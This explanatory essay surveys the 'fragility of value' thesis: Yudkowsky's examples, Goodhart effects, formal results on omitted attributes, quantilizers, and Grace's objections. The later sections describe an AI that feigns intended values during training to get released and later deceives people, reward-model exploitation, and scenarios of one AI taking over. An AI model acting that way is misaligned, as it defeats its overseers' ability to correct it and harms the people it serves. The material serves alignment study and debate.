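# Fragility of Value: Would Losing One Part of Human Values Lose Nearly Everything?

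## What did Yudkowsky claim, and why did he believe it?

The fragility of value thesis concerns what happens when a very powerful agent pursues goals that resemble human values but leave something out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed it in a January 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will "contain almost nothing of worth". Metamorals are the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals. He had in mind an agent that controls everything in its light cone, the region of space and time that its actions can affect.

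Yudkowsky claimed that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would leave the future without value. This is narrower than the title suggests, because he thought other losses would not do so: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". He gave no full list of the essential dimensions, but eleven days earlier, in *In Praise of Boredom*, he had named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. He also allowed there that humans might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just those few, which hints that losing much of the other detail could be tolerable.

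### Complexity of value

People want some things for their own sake and others for what they bring about. In Yudkowsky's example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone gives penicillin to a sick sister. The sister's life is a terminal value, while the penicillin has only instrumental value, which it would lose if it stopped working.

A simple model of a decision-maker separates the two. A value function U (economists call it a "utility function") gives each possible outcome o a number for how good it is. The agent also has beliefs P(o | a) about how likely each outcome is if it takes action a. It picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum over all outcomes of P(o | a) × U(o). Suppose the sister's survival scores 1 and her death 0, and penicillin raises her chance of living from 30% to 90%. Giving it is then worth 0.6 more than withholding it, entirely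 because it makes her survival more likely. A paperclip maximizer, the standard example in this literature, is an agent whose U counts only paperclips. It may still be brilliant at physics and patient in its plans, since a simple U doesn't limit how good the agent's beliefs are.

Complexity of value is the claim that U, for a human being, takes a long description to write down. Yudkowsky illustrated it in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that has no mind. It contains a small time machine, and the user sets the probability that it will reset time after each outcome. If the chance of a reset is 99% after heads and 1% after tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100. Suppose the user is in a wheelchair and sees their mother inside a burning building. The user points the pump at her photograph and makes resets less likely the farther she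 gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

Each patch to the wish requires another, because what the user wants includes her life, her health, her peace of mind, the survival of the family dog if possible, and many other judgements about which trades are acceptable. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than a whole human morality is safe. He measured size by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing, in this case every judgement the person would make. That length is finite but large. In a May 2024 note, he stressed that his point was about what one would have to get a superintelligence to want, not what it could understand.

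One good objection to the story is that firefighters bring people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions do. Suppose the chance of a rescue is 1 in 100 and the chance of an explosion is 1 in a million. A pump that accepts any outcome in which the mother is outside within twenty minutes would then produce 10,000 rescues for every explosion. An explosion becomes more likely than a rescue only if the pump's setting favours great distance by more than 10,000 to one. The incomplete wish therefore becomes deadly when the device strongly favours extreme scores, a pattern that later writers named extremal Goodhart.

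The wiki entry *Complexity of value* gives another, simpler argument for complexity. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. People's preferences for these things don't seem to reduce to one another, and nobody would expect to fit them all into a page of code. The entry concedes that no one can establish for certain that human values are complex without first settling what makes a value judgement correct.

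*Thou Art Godshatter*, another of Yudkowsky's essays from 2007, discusses why humans want so many things. Natural selection favours only the spread of gene variants, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. An organism that aimed at fitness directly would need a concept that biologists worked out only in the last century, and early brains could not foresee that eating fat now would help them survive the winter. Selection therefore produced short-term rewards that went along with reproduction: the taste of sugar, sex, status, care for siblings, the pleasure of finding things out. When hominids began to plan, they planned how to get these rewards. This is why humans use birth control, which would make no sense for a creature that aimed at fitness. The single criterion of fitness had splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". If that history is right, the only short formula behind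 human values is genetic fitness, which humans reject as a goal as soon as they hear it, and there is little reason to expect a mind with a different history to develop the same desires.

Complexity makes it likely that a designer will leave out part of human values, but whether the omission is ruinous depends on how the parts combine. Suppose there are a thousand goods, each worth up to one point, and an agent has enough resources to produce them all. If its value function omits one, it still produces 999 points out of 1,000. Now suppose a much simpler value function, the amount of joy multiplied by the amount of truth. An agent with ten units of effort that cares only about joy spends all ten on it and produces 10 × 0 = 0, while an even split would have produced 5 × 5 = 25. Yudkowsky offered examples to address how the parts of human values combine.

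### Three minds with one part missing

A mind that had almost all human values but lacked boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, would find the best experience it could and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. Nothing would be wrong with the experience itself, which might be the high point of a life if lived once.

The verdict that this future is worth almost nothing depends on the premise that repeating an experience adds little value. If an experience has value v and the agent produces N copies, simply adding them up gives N × v, an astronomically good result. If each copy adds little, the total stays close to v. Yudkowsky held the second view, but not all his readers agreed. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* answered that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and another saw no reason to avoid collapsing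 into pure pleasure once nobody else was suffering.

Boredom is itself intricate, so it can be lost by being defined badly as well as by being left out. People do not tire of breathing or of the laws of physics, but they would tire of playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever, even if the shade of a few pixels changed each time. An agent with a slightly different idea of what counts as "the same" could satisfy its own boredom with new pixels and still produce what a human would call endless repetition.

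The next mind knows which feelings humans most enjoy but has lost the idea that the feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover, or helped a friend, though it has done none of these things. Even its feeling of constant novelty is false. Yudkowsky compares this mind to an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that supplies any experience a person likes while their body floats in a tank.

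The reverse case is an agent that keeps every human value except the value of conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. This is probably the case people would most firmly judge worthless, since even those who would accept the experience machine want someone to be inside it. But Yudkowsky admitted that he did not quite know whether such an agent could exist, because consciousness still confused him.

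### The argument

Yudkowsky's examples rest on a general argument, which he summed up as "No free lunch". He argued that valuable things exist because some agent whose goals include them acts to bring them about. Art and friendship will not appear by themselves, just as a paperclip maximizer does not get paperclips without making them.

Yudkowsky also argued that most possible goals do not aim at such things. An early critic pointed out that "most" needs a measure. The wiki entry *Random utility function* suggests writing value functions as computer programs and drawing one at random, with longer programs less likely. Under the usual rule, each extra bit halves a program's weight. If a faithful description of human values took only 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence, its weight would be around 2^−1000, or one in 10^301. Nobody builds an AI by drawing programs at random, so this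 number measures how small the target is, but not how likely designers are to hit it.

Yudkowsky argues that an agent that missed the target would not correct itself, because it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. He and Nate Soares give an example in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible considers rebuilding itself to pursue happiness. It correctly predicts that its future self would be happy and would never want to change back, but it declines because it also predicts fewer cubes. A human who could take a pill that caused a lifelong obsession with cubes would decline for a similar reason.

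Yudkowsky also assumed, mostly without saying so, that a single goal system would end up in charge. If several agents with different goals share the future, a value that one lacks may survive in another.

The argument also supports only part of the thesis. It explains why an agent with goals unrelated to human values would produce nothing that humans value, but not why an agent with nearly all human values would do the same, since that agent does aim at valuable things. For goals that are nearly right, the thesis depends on the three examples, and critics such as Katja Grace have asked whether the small errors we should expect would resemble the clean removal of a whole dimension.

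Yudkowsky spent much of the essay answering cosmopolitans, who would let the future go its own way and be happy for alien minds that found meaning in goals we cannot understand. He shared the sentiment, and expected a good future to contain strange beings trading unimaginable goods and living lives he could never follow. But he argued that delight in variety is itself a value that some humans hold but a paperclip maximizer lacks. Cosmopolitans who picture a wonderfully alien civilisation assume, without saying so, that its members are conscious, enjoy themselves, learn, and do not repeat one moment forever, which already covers most of what humans value. He added that saying values should be free to change for the better requires a standard of "better", which at present exists only in human brains.

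This argument works against anyone who expects a good future to arrive unaided. It is weaker against someone who agrees that one won't but says a future with half the values on the list would be worth about half as much.

### Does boredom arise by itself?

Critics have particularly disputed the boredom example. They argue that any competent agent has to explore, because one that did the same thing all day would miss better methods. Evolution gave humans boredom for this reason, they say, and any other capable mind will acquire it for the same reason. On this view, a gold-mining machine would not get bored with digging, but it would get bored with research that never produced useful results.

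Yudkowsky replies that an agent that explores only for gain stops when further search yields too little. In *In Praise of Boredom*, his example is a paperclip maximizer that at first puts much of its effort into finding better ways to harvest stars and make clips. As the search yields less, the agent thinks less and produces more, always by the best method it has found. He argues similarly about curiosity in *Thou Art Godshatter*. An agent that knows idle investigation sometimes turns up useful facts will set aside resources for it, even without a love of learning.

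A small calculation makes the reply concrete. An agent faces a million options. Each pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, every amount is equally likely, and the agent finds out what an option pays only by trying it. It has a billion turns. Say its best option so far pays b. An untried option pays 1/2 on average, so trying one costs b − 1/2 this turn. In return the agent may find something better to use for the remaining R turns, and the average improvement is (1 − b)²/2 per turn. Exploring is worthwhile as long as

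R × (1 − b)²/2 > b − 1/2.

With a billion turns left, that condition fails once b passes about 0.99997, which the agent can expect to happen after about 32,000 tries. It then repeats one option for more than 999.9 million turns and never goes back to exploring, because R only shrinks. With a hundred times as many turns, the share spent exploring falls from about 1 in 32,000 to roughly 1 in 300,000. If the same agent had a terminal dislike of repetition, so that each option gave a reward only the first thousand times, it would spread its billion turns over all million options.

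Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with cheesecake in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It. An AI that wants the tastiest cheesecake has a billion galaxies. It takes a million years and uses up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, then turns the other galaxies into cheesecake of the tastiest kind it found.

The calculation assumes that payoffs stay fixed, and the critics' better arguments are against that assumption. A commenter on the announcement of Yudkowsky's 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* objected that just working out how to expand through a galaxy would take a very long time, given the scale of the experiments. That is true, but a long time can still be a small fraction of the whole. Rivals are a more serious problem, because if other agents keep changing the environment, old answers become outdated and the search never ends. The reply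 therefore depends on the premise that one agent wins. Even if rivals remain, the endless search is for better ways to compete, which might or might not contain anything a human would enjoy.

A 2025 objection draws on the behavior of large language models, which learn by predicting human text. These models tend to fall into loops. Once a phrase has repeated, another repeat becomes more likely. On this view, useful agents built on such models will need a mechanism for breaking loops, over seconds and perhaps over years, and that mechanism would be a kind of boredom. One proponent tentatively estimates a chance of about 90% that AI successors would get bored in a way humans could value.

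This adds to the critics' case because it depends only on what builders will have to install, not on exploration being the best policy. Yudkowsky and Soares leave room for it when they grant that language models may end up wanting some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. But they expect a smarter successor to replace such drives with a calculation of what new information is worth. Also, a loop-breaker that reacts to exact repetition would still allow trivial variation, such as a change of a few pixels. So Yudkowsky seems right that the need to explore does not by itself produce the human taste for novelty. His argument does not settle whether the AI systems people actually build will have something close to that taste, which is an empirical question.

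### The 2011 paper

Yudkowsky presented the thesis at an academic conference on artificial general intelligence in a six-page paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He used "Friendly AI" to mean a self-improving, eventually superintelligent system with a good outcome. He answered two common reactions to the problem. Some people propose a simple design that they think will work, and he responded to them with the complexity of value. Others say that constraining our creations is undesirable or unnecessary, and he gave them the same reply as the cosmopolitan. The paper also recommends, more clearly than the 2009 essay did, that the system learn human values in detail and treat what it learns as the starting point for further reflection.

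One reader quoted a complaint that this was an attack on a straw man, since nobody seriously proposed trivial goals any more. Even Bill Hibbard, whose plan to keep humans "happy" Yudkowsky had criticized, had something more complex in mind. The complaint somewhat weakens the case for complexity but not the case for fragility, because a designer who fully agrees that the goals must be complex can still leave out one part.

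## When does a small error in values become a total loss?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the question of whether value is fragile is incomplete. In Turner's account, fragility is how much the worth of the outcome changes for a given kind of error in the goals, under a given kind of optimization. The same flawed value function could ruin the future if an agent searches everywhere for the highest score, but do little harm if the agent searches less hard. Two people who agree completely about human values can still disagree about fragility if one pictures a single all-powerful maximizer and the other pictures a society that can correct its machines.

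Whether a small error can cause a total loss also depends on how the error is measured. The online note *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of a value function changes about one bit of its description, yet an agent that maximizes the result will produce the worst world it can. This error is small when measured in bits, but it changes the scores enormously. If a proxy's score for every possible outcome is within ε of the true value, an agent that maximizes the proxy loses at most 2ε, a bound that Turner also mentions. This is because the proxy can overrate the outcome the agent picks by at most ε and underrate the best outcome by at most ε. For example, if values run from 0 to 100 and every score is right to within one point, the agent ends up within two points of the best possible world. A total loss therefore requires a large error in the score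 of some outcome, and it depends on whether optimization leads the agent to that error.

### Extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives the example of a university department that tries to publish as many papers as possible. At first the department's research improves. But time is limited, so its members eventually stop caring whether the papers are original or important, and publish many variations of the same one.

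This is extremal Goodhart. Within the ordinary range, more papers meant more research. The highest counts lie outside that range, and the department can reach them only by giving up things the count doesn't measure.

In this example with invented numbers, an agent divides 100 units of effort between pleasure (a) and novelty (b). Suppose true value is √(ab), so each good is worthless without the other. The best split is then 50 and 50, which is worth 50. The last row of the table instead uses √a + √b as true value, which has a maximum of about 14.1.

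| True value | What the agent maximizes | Pleasure and novelty | True value reached | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(ab) | √(ab) | 50 and 50 | 50 | 100% |
| √(ab) | a | 100 and 0 | 0 | 0% |
| √(ab) | a^0.9 × b^0.1 | 90 and 10 | 30 | 60% |
| √(ab) | 0.9a + 0.1b | 100 and 0 | 0 | 0% |
| √a + √b | a | 100 and 0 | 10 | 71% |

Suppose the agent that counts only pleasure starts with 10 units of pleasure and 90 of novelty, for a true value of 30. As it shifts effort toward pleasure, true value rises to 50 at the even split, so up to that point the proxy appears to work. Then true value falls, slowly at first, and reaches zero when the last unit of novelty is gone.

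As with joy and truth earlier, leaving out one good loses all the value when the two goods multiply, but only 29% when their square roots add. The form of the error also matters, so a complete list of human values would not be enough to prevent a total loss. Two of the proxies include both goods and weight them nine to one, yet one keeps 60% of the value and the other keeps none. Under the product, each unit of novelty is worth more as novelty runs out, so the agent keeps some. Under the weighted sum, a unit of pleasure is always worth nine units of novelty, so the agent trades all the novelty away.

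### Leaving an attribute out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omissions in a more general model. It describes the world by a list of L attributes. Human utility U rises with every attribute, and so does a cost C, which can't exceed a fixed budget. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the agent a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise the proxy's score.

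If the agent eventually settles on one state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase its score, so it would not yet have settled.

An attribute falling to its floor is not always a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable (mathematically, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility is compact). This holds, for example, when utility and resource use both add up across attributes and each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses. Second, an omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. When both conditions hold, the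 result doesn't depend on which attributes the designer chose to count or how the agent searches.

Their example is a website that ranks content. Utility is the sum of four things the designer cares about: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can total at most 100, so utility peaks at 20, with 5 of each. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the agent ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. That is 29% below the best, the same proportion as in the last row of the table above, and far from a total loss. When values add, unlimited harm requires an omitted attribute that can go very far below zero. Well-being might be like this, since it can turn into misery. Novelty seems different because nothing is less novel than complete repetition, so the boredom example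 only works if values multiply or combine in a similar way.

Neth objects that the model covers only what he calls subset proxies, which leave attributes out. A proxy could also count everything but with the wrong weights, or track something that is only correlated with what people care about. He also thinks the compactness condition is the wrong one, and gives an example that satisfies it. True value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. An agent that maximizes only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it started with 2 units of each, true value rises slightly, because beauty could fall by only 2 before reaching zero. The condition also excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, though proxies can fail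 in those cases too.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and any world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. This seems easy to believe of novelty or friendship. If the condition holds, an agent that fully maximizes the proxy will make the world worse than it is today, but that is a much weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's "almost nothing of worth".

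Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But the agent would then have to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy. At each step they would include the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they require, let the agent work for a while, and then choose again or switch it off. In the pleasure and novelty example, they would reward pleasure while it was scarce and stop at the even split. Revising the proxy this way guarantees improvement if the agent wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond.

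Neth doubts that people could carry out the revisions, since they use proxies precisely because they can't measure everything they value. He suggests the more modest rule of stopping when things start to get worse. Even this rule requires people to notice the decline in time and the AI to let them switch it off.

### Agreement almost everywhere

Designers might instead train an agent until its values match human values in nearly every case. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked what such a match would guarantee. In their model, designers use some test to check that the agent's value function is close enough to the human one, then let the agent optimize without limit. The researchers call a value function catastrophic if optimizing it drives human value to its lowest possible level, however the optimizer works.

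The analysis begins with a world that has a finite number of states, each with a value between 0 and 1. The example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Two trains approach, and they crash if both turn.

| State of the junction | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
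| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three states out of four, but it will always choose the crash. Cross and colleagues proved that if humans rate no state as perfect, an agent can be catastrophic while being wrong about only one state, however many states there are. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 states, so an agent could agree with humans about more than 99.9999% of them and still be catastrophic. If humans rate some states as perfect, a catastrophic agent has to be wrong about all of those as well as the worst state, provided that humans assign at least three different values.

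Real worlds vary continuously, so Cross and colleagues also considered states described by numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Here an agent passes the test if its values differ from human values by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. They proved that however small α and β are, some catastrophic value function passes. They constructed one by adding a thin spike to the human value function at the worst state, so that the agent rates that state highest. Testers who sample states at random will probably miss the spike. If it covers a billionth of the possibilities, a million random checks have about one chance in a thousand of finding it, but a strong enough optimizer will find it. The 2ε bound doesn't apply, because it requires the agent's scores to be nearly right in every state.

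In Cross and colleagues' last case, the agent values every attribute that humans value but trades them off differently. It will end up somewhere on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. They proved that for any point on this frontier, some proxy of this kind leads the agent to that point or arbitrarily close to it. The worst possible outcome is therefore the point on the frontier that humans value least. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Such an agent could buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The weighted sum of pleasure and novelty fails in the same way. Human value falls to the lowest level of any feasible state only if the set of feasible states has a rather unnatural shape.

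Cross and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of these results, which prove that harmful proxies exist but not that training is likely to produce them. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The function with the spike is an odd one for a learning system to arrive at. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each value function, which their model doesn't include.

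Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, do bring in probabilities. They treat human values as a random draw and calculate how many bits of information about those values a proxy must contain if a highly capable agent is to do well on average. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, a fraction s of outcomes is safe, and any given outcome turns out to be attainable with probability p. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability v, where v is greater than s, the proxy needs at least

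(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))] bits.

The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so they must identify safe outcomes for many contingencies. Suppose that one outcome in 100 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer would accept success half the time. The formula then gives about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical digital photograph. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

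The calculation also assumes that knowing the worth of one outcome doesn't help predict the worth of any other. But by human values, two worlds that differ by one pebble are about equally good. Marklund and colleagues therefore group similar outcomes together, and argue that the information requirement can remain just as large if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Their model still treats the groups as independent of each other, so an agent that learned general principles from examples would need less information than the formula suggests.

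### How heavy are the tails?

Whether an agent will run into a large error also depends on how often large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy's score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. They examine how V changes as an agent accepts only higher and higher values of U.

The answer depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. Suppose an outcome's score is its true value V plus an error X, and that V and X are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. On average, half of any high score is then true value, so an outcome that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5, and selecting for higher scores brings more value. Now suppose X is instead heavy-tailed, as financial returns are, so that huge errors are rare but much more common than huge values of V. A very high score then almost always comes from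 a huge error on an ordinary outcome. As the score required for selection rises, the expected true value falls back toward its average before selection.

This catastrophe is milder than Yudkowsky's. Kwa and colleagues mean that the agent does no better than if it had not optimized at all. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns to produce answers that get high scores from a reward model trained on human ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an enormous reward while hardly straying if it very rarely gives an answer with an extremely high score.

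Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, partly by scoring tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one of the tests was ambiguous. That is somewhat reassuring, but the guarantee for light tails also requires errors to be independent of true value, and they doubt that this holds in practice. In their example, V follows a bell curve, and the proxy scores very good and very bad outcomes perfectly. Its scores for middling outcomes are noisy but right on average. The very highest scores then all belong to middling outcomes, because only those have errors that can raise their scores so far. Some kind of dependence between error and true value may explain why earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually fell as optimization against a reward model continued.

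### Optimizing less

If the danger lies at the extremes, an agent could avoid them. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in its place, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so q = 0.1 means the top 10%.

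A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of actions never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution would. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution when it picks from the top 10%, and at most a hundred times when it picks from the top 1% (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). If the proxy mistakenly gives the top score to the worst of a million states, a maximizer picks that state every time, while a quantilizer using the top 10% of a uniform distribution picks it on average once in 100,000 tries.

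Quantilizing gives much weaker protection when the error isn't rare. In the pleasure and novelty example, where true value is √(ab), a random split is worth about 39 on average. An agent that counts only pleasure and picks at random from the top 10% of splits gets about 20, and from the top 1% about 7. Both results are better than the maximizer's zero but worse than not optimizing at all. Quantilizing does much better with a sensible base distribution. If people always choose between 40 and 60 units of pleasure, the top 10% of their choices are worth about 49, close to the best possible 50, even though the proxy ignores novelty. Ryan Carey reached a similar conclusion in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019). He found that quantilizing has a better guarantee than either imitation or full optimization when the human demonstrations are good enough and the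 proxy overrates performance, but that one of those two does better when the proxy underrates it.

Taylor also found that quantilizers are weaker when decisions are repeated. If each action can be up to ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, then over ten decisions a particular harmful sequence could become up to ten billion times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, with an added assumption about how costs at different times relate, and shows that computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. A writer at Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer in practice is still an open problem.

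Marklund and colleagues found a similar benefit in their own model. Under a mild condition, some limited amount of optimization for a well-chosen proxy does better than none, even when the proxy carries very little information about human values. They call this Goldilocks' law. But limiting optimization also makes a system more likely to miss very good options. If a person would think of some brilliant cure only once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer that imitates people and picks from the top 10% of their attempts will propose it at most once in a hundred billion.

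## Would values that are only slightly wrong really be so bad?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, complained in 2019 that Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of error. In each, someone seems to have written down human values from memory and left out a whole item, such as boredom or consciousness. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting that faces have nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces makes different mistakes, and its pictures usually look very much like faces. She guessed that values learned from data would also be only mildly wrong, and would keep far more of what matters than a handwritten list.

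Grace (2022) took the comparison further in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She looked at a website of machine-made portraits and found almost none with odd anatomy, let alone a missing nose, though she had once seen a face made of neon green goo. A trained system doesn't leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. In her view, Yudkowsky's examples show that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero, but they are little evidence about smaller changes. She suspected that in 2009 the plan had seemed closer to writing values down by hand, and that people had kept the lesson without updating it for deep learning.

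Yudkowsky has made a claim about smaller changes too, in a remark that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes. He imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that its value drops quickly as it mutates. But random mutation is also a poor model of the errors that training leaves. Changing one byte of a program can change anything the program does, whereas training corrects a system most strongly where its answers are furthest off.

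Grace also said she could not describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. Would it be a disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or cared a little more about satisfaction relative to joy than it should? In the earlier example of pleasure and novelty, an agent that weights pleasure slightly too heavily, at 55 to 45, keeps 99.5% of the value if its value function multiplies the two goods, but none if it adds them. This suggests that Grace is right about small errors in the weights, provided that the AI has also learned that people want a balance. But an AI that has learned the right list of goods and treats them as interchangeable is an example of the slight but catastrophic difference she could not describe.

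### How far off would the values be?

Grace argues that "human values" is a region, not a single point. People would probably still disagree somewhat after thinking for as long as they liked, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went. If an AI's values fall inside that region, letting it shape the future is no worse in expectation than letting some other human do so. A larger region around this one contains agents whose values are worse but whom laws and incentives keep in line. Grace concedes that this outer region is probably smaller for very capable AIs.

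Grace calls the distance between an AI's values and human values d, and asks whether training can make it small enough. More data reduces it. People also seem to learn many of their values from examples, so an AI's errors might be about as large as the differences between people. The one exception she names is that training might produce an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values so that its makers will release it.

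A reply to her 2019 essay had explained that this matters because training shapes an AI's values only through its behavior. If an AI behaves perfectly in order to be released, training has nothing to correct, so the AI's values could be completely different from ours. This possibility removes one reason to expect errors in an AI's values to be small, though it doesn't make small errors more harmful. An AI that was honest during training might also start deceiving people later if it discovers that deception serves its slightly wrong goals.

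In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that the gap between human values and an AI's values could be larger than people commonly acknowledge, and that current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe. They also dispute Grace's view that useful AI systems might pursue a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. They say that a system's ability to reliably achieve its objectives is what matters, and that this ability becomes more dangerous as the objectives become more complex.

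### Correction against growth

Grace also objected in 2019 that the fragility argument assumes an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems instead become a growing part of the world while people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on how fast people correct errors in their values compared with how fast the systems gain influence.

If AI systems take over decisions more slowly, people have more time to reduce the error in the systems' values, but a given error does just as much damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems make 1% of important decisions today and their share doubles every year, so that they make all of them after about 6.6 years. If people halve the error every year, about 1% of the original error is left by then. If halving it takes three years, about 22% is left. How bad it would be to be stuck with that 22% depends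 on how fragile value is.

Grace noted that the world already runs on imperfectly aligned agents, including corporations, political movements and most individuals, and that law and social pressure push them back toward what people broadly want. She found this "already pretty alarming", but wasn't convinced that imperfect AI would be worse, and thought it might even help. One commenter replied that these restraints work because no single actor is much stronger than the rest; governments, for example, can't eliminate dissent. An AI more powerful than most other actors combined would not face the same limits, even if it had gained its power gradually.

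In a related argument, Jenner and Treutlein say that slightly superhuman systems might do best by working within human institutions, but that at some level of capability a single system could take over. A critic of their reply answered that the level needed for a takeover keeps rising, because people gain experience in controlling AI and can use some AI systems to keep others in check. The outcome depends on whether defences improve as quickly as the most capable system, which neither side measured.

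Steve Byrnes, another commenter on Grace's essay, described a way to keep correction possible even if AI gains power quickly. A corrigible AI, one that accepts correction and shutdown, would ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could still correct its values later. For this to work, its designers would still have to make it understand and respect people's desire to stay in control.

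Grace also doubted that a future with some remaining error would be worthless. By the time AI values became permanent, they might be good enough to produce what people would recognize as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one. Another commenter worried about that difference, because the arrival of advanced AI might be humanity's last good chance to get its values right, and any remaining error would then be permanent.

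### What counts as a small difference?

All these arguments depend on knowing what it means for values to be "slightly" wrong. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Grace's essay that we don't know this. Two outcomes that seem very similar to an AI may seem very different to a person. For example, an AI that judges similarity by outward behavior would consider a city of conscious people almost the same as a city of unconscious machines that act just like them. It would count replacing the people with the machines as a tiny error, while most people would think the replacement destroyed everything that mattered.

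Wentworth later sketched a simple mathematical picture of how quickly value falls as the world departs from the best possible one in different directions. As an invented example, suppose value is 100 − x² − 100y², where x and y measure two kinds of departure. An AI whose favourite world is off by one unit in x still produces 99 points, but if it's off by one unit in y it produces none, even though the two errors are the same size when measured in x and y. In this picture, value is fragile only if the AI's errors tend to fall in the directions where value falls quickly, so someone would need to find out whether they do. Wentworth said that the picture had a long list of problems.

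Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied that machine learning seems to learn well which things are similar. Simple handwritten rules for recognizing images or speech would be hopelessly fragile too, but trained systems do these tasks well. He predicted that a vision system trained on rich enough data would learn nearly the same concept of a tree as people have, although it might not learn what a Christmas tree is.

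Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values. He argued that predicting images well doesn't guarantee that a system groups things as people do, and that nobody knows how to check whether it does for something as poorly understood as human values. Shah answered that he was predicting what would probably happen, not claiming that anyone could verify it. Wentworth thought a safety argument that nobody can verify is of little use. He compared relying on one to building the world's largest bridge without simulations, on the grounds that smaller bridges of the same design have stood up.

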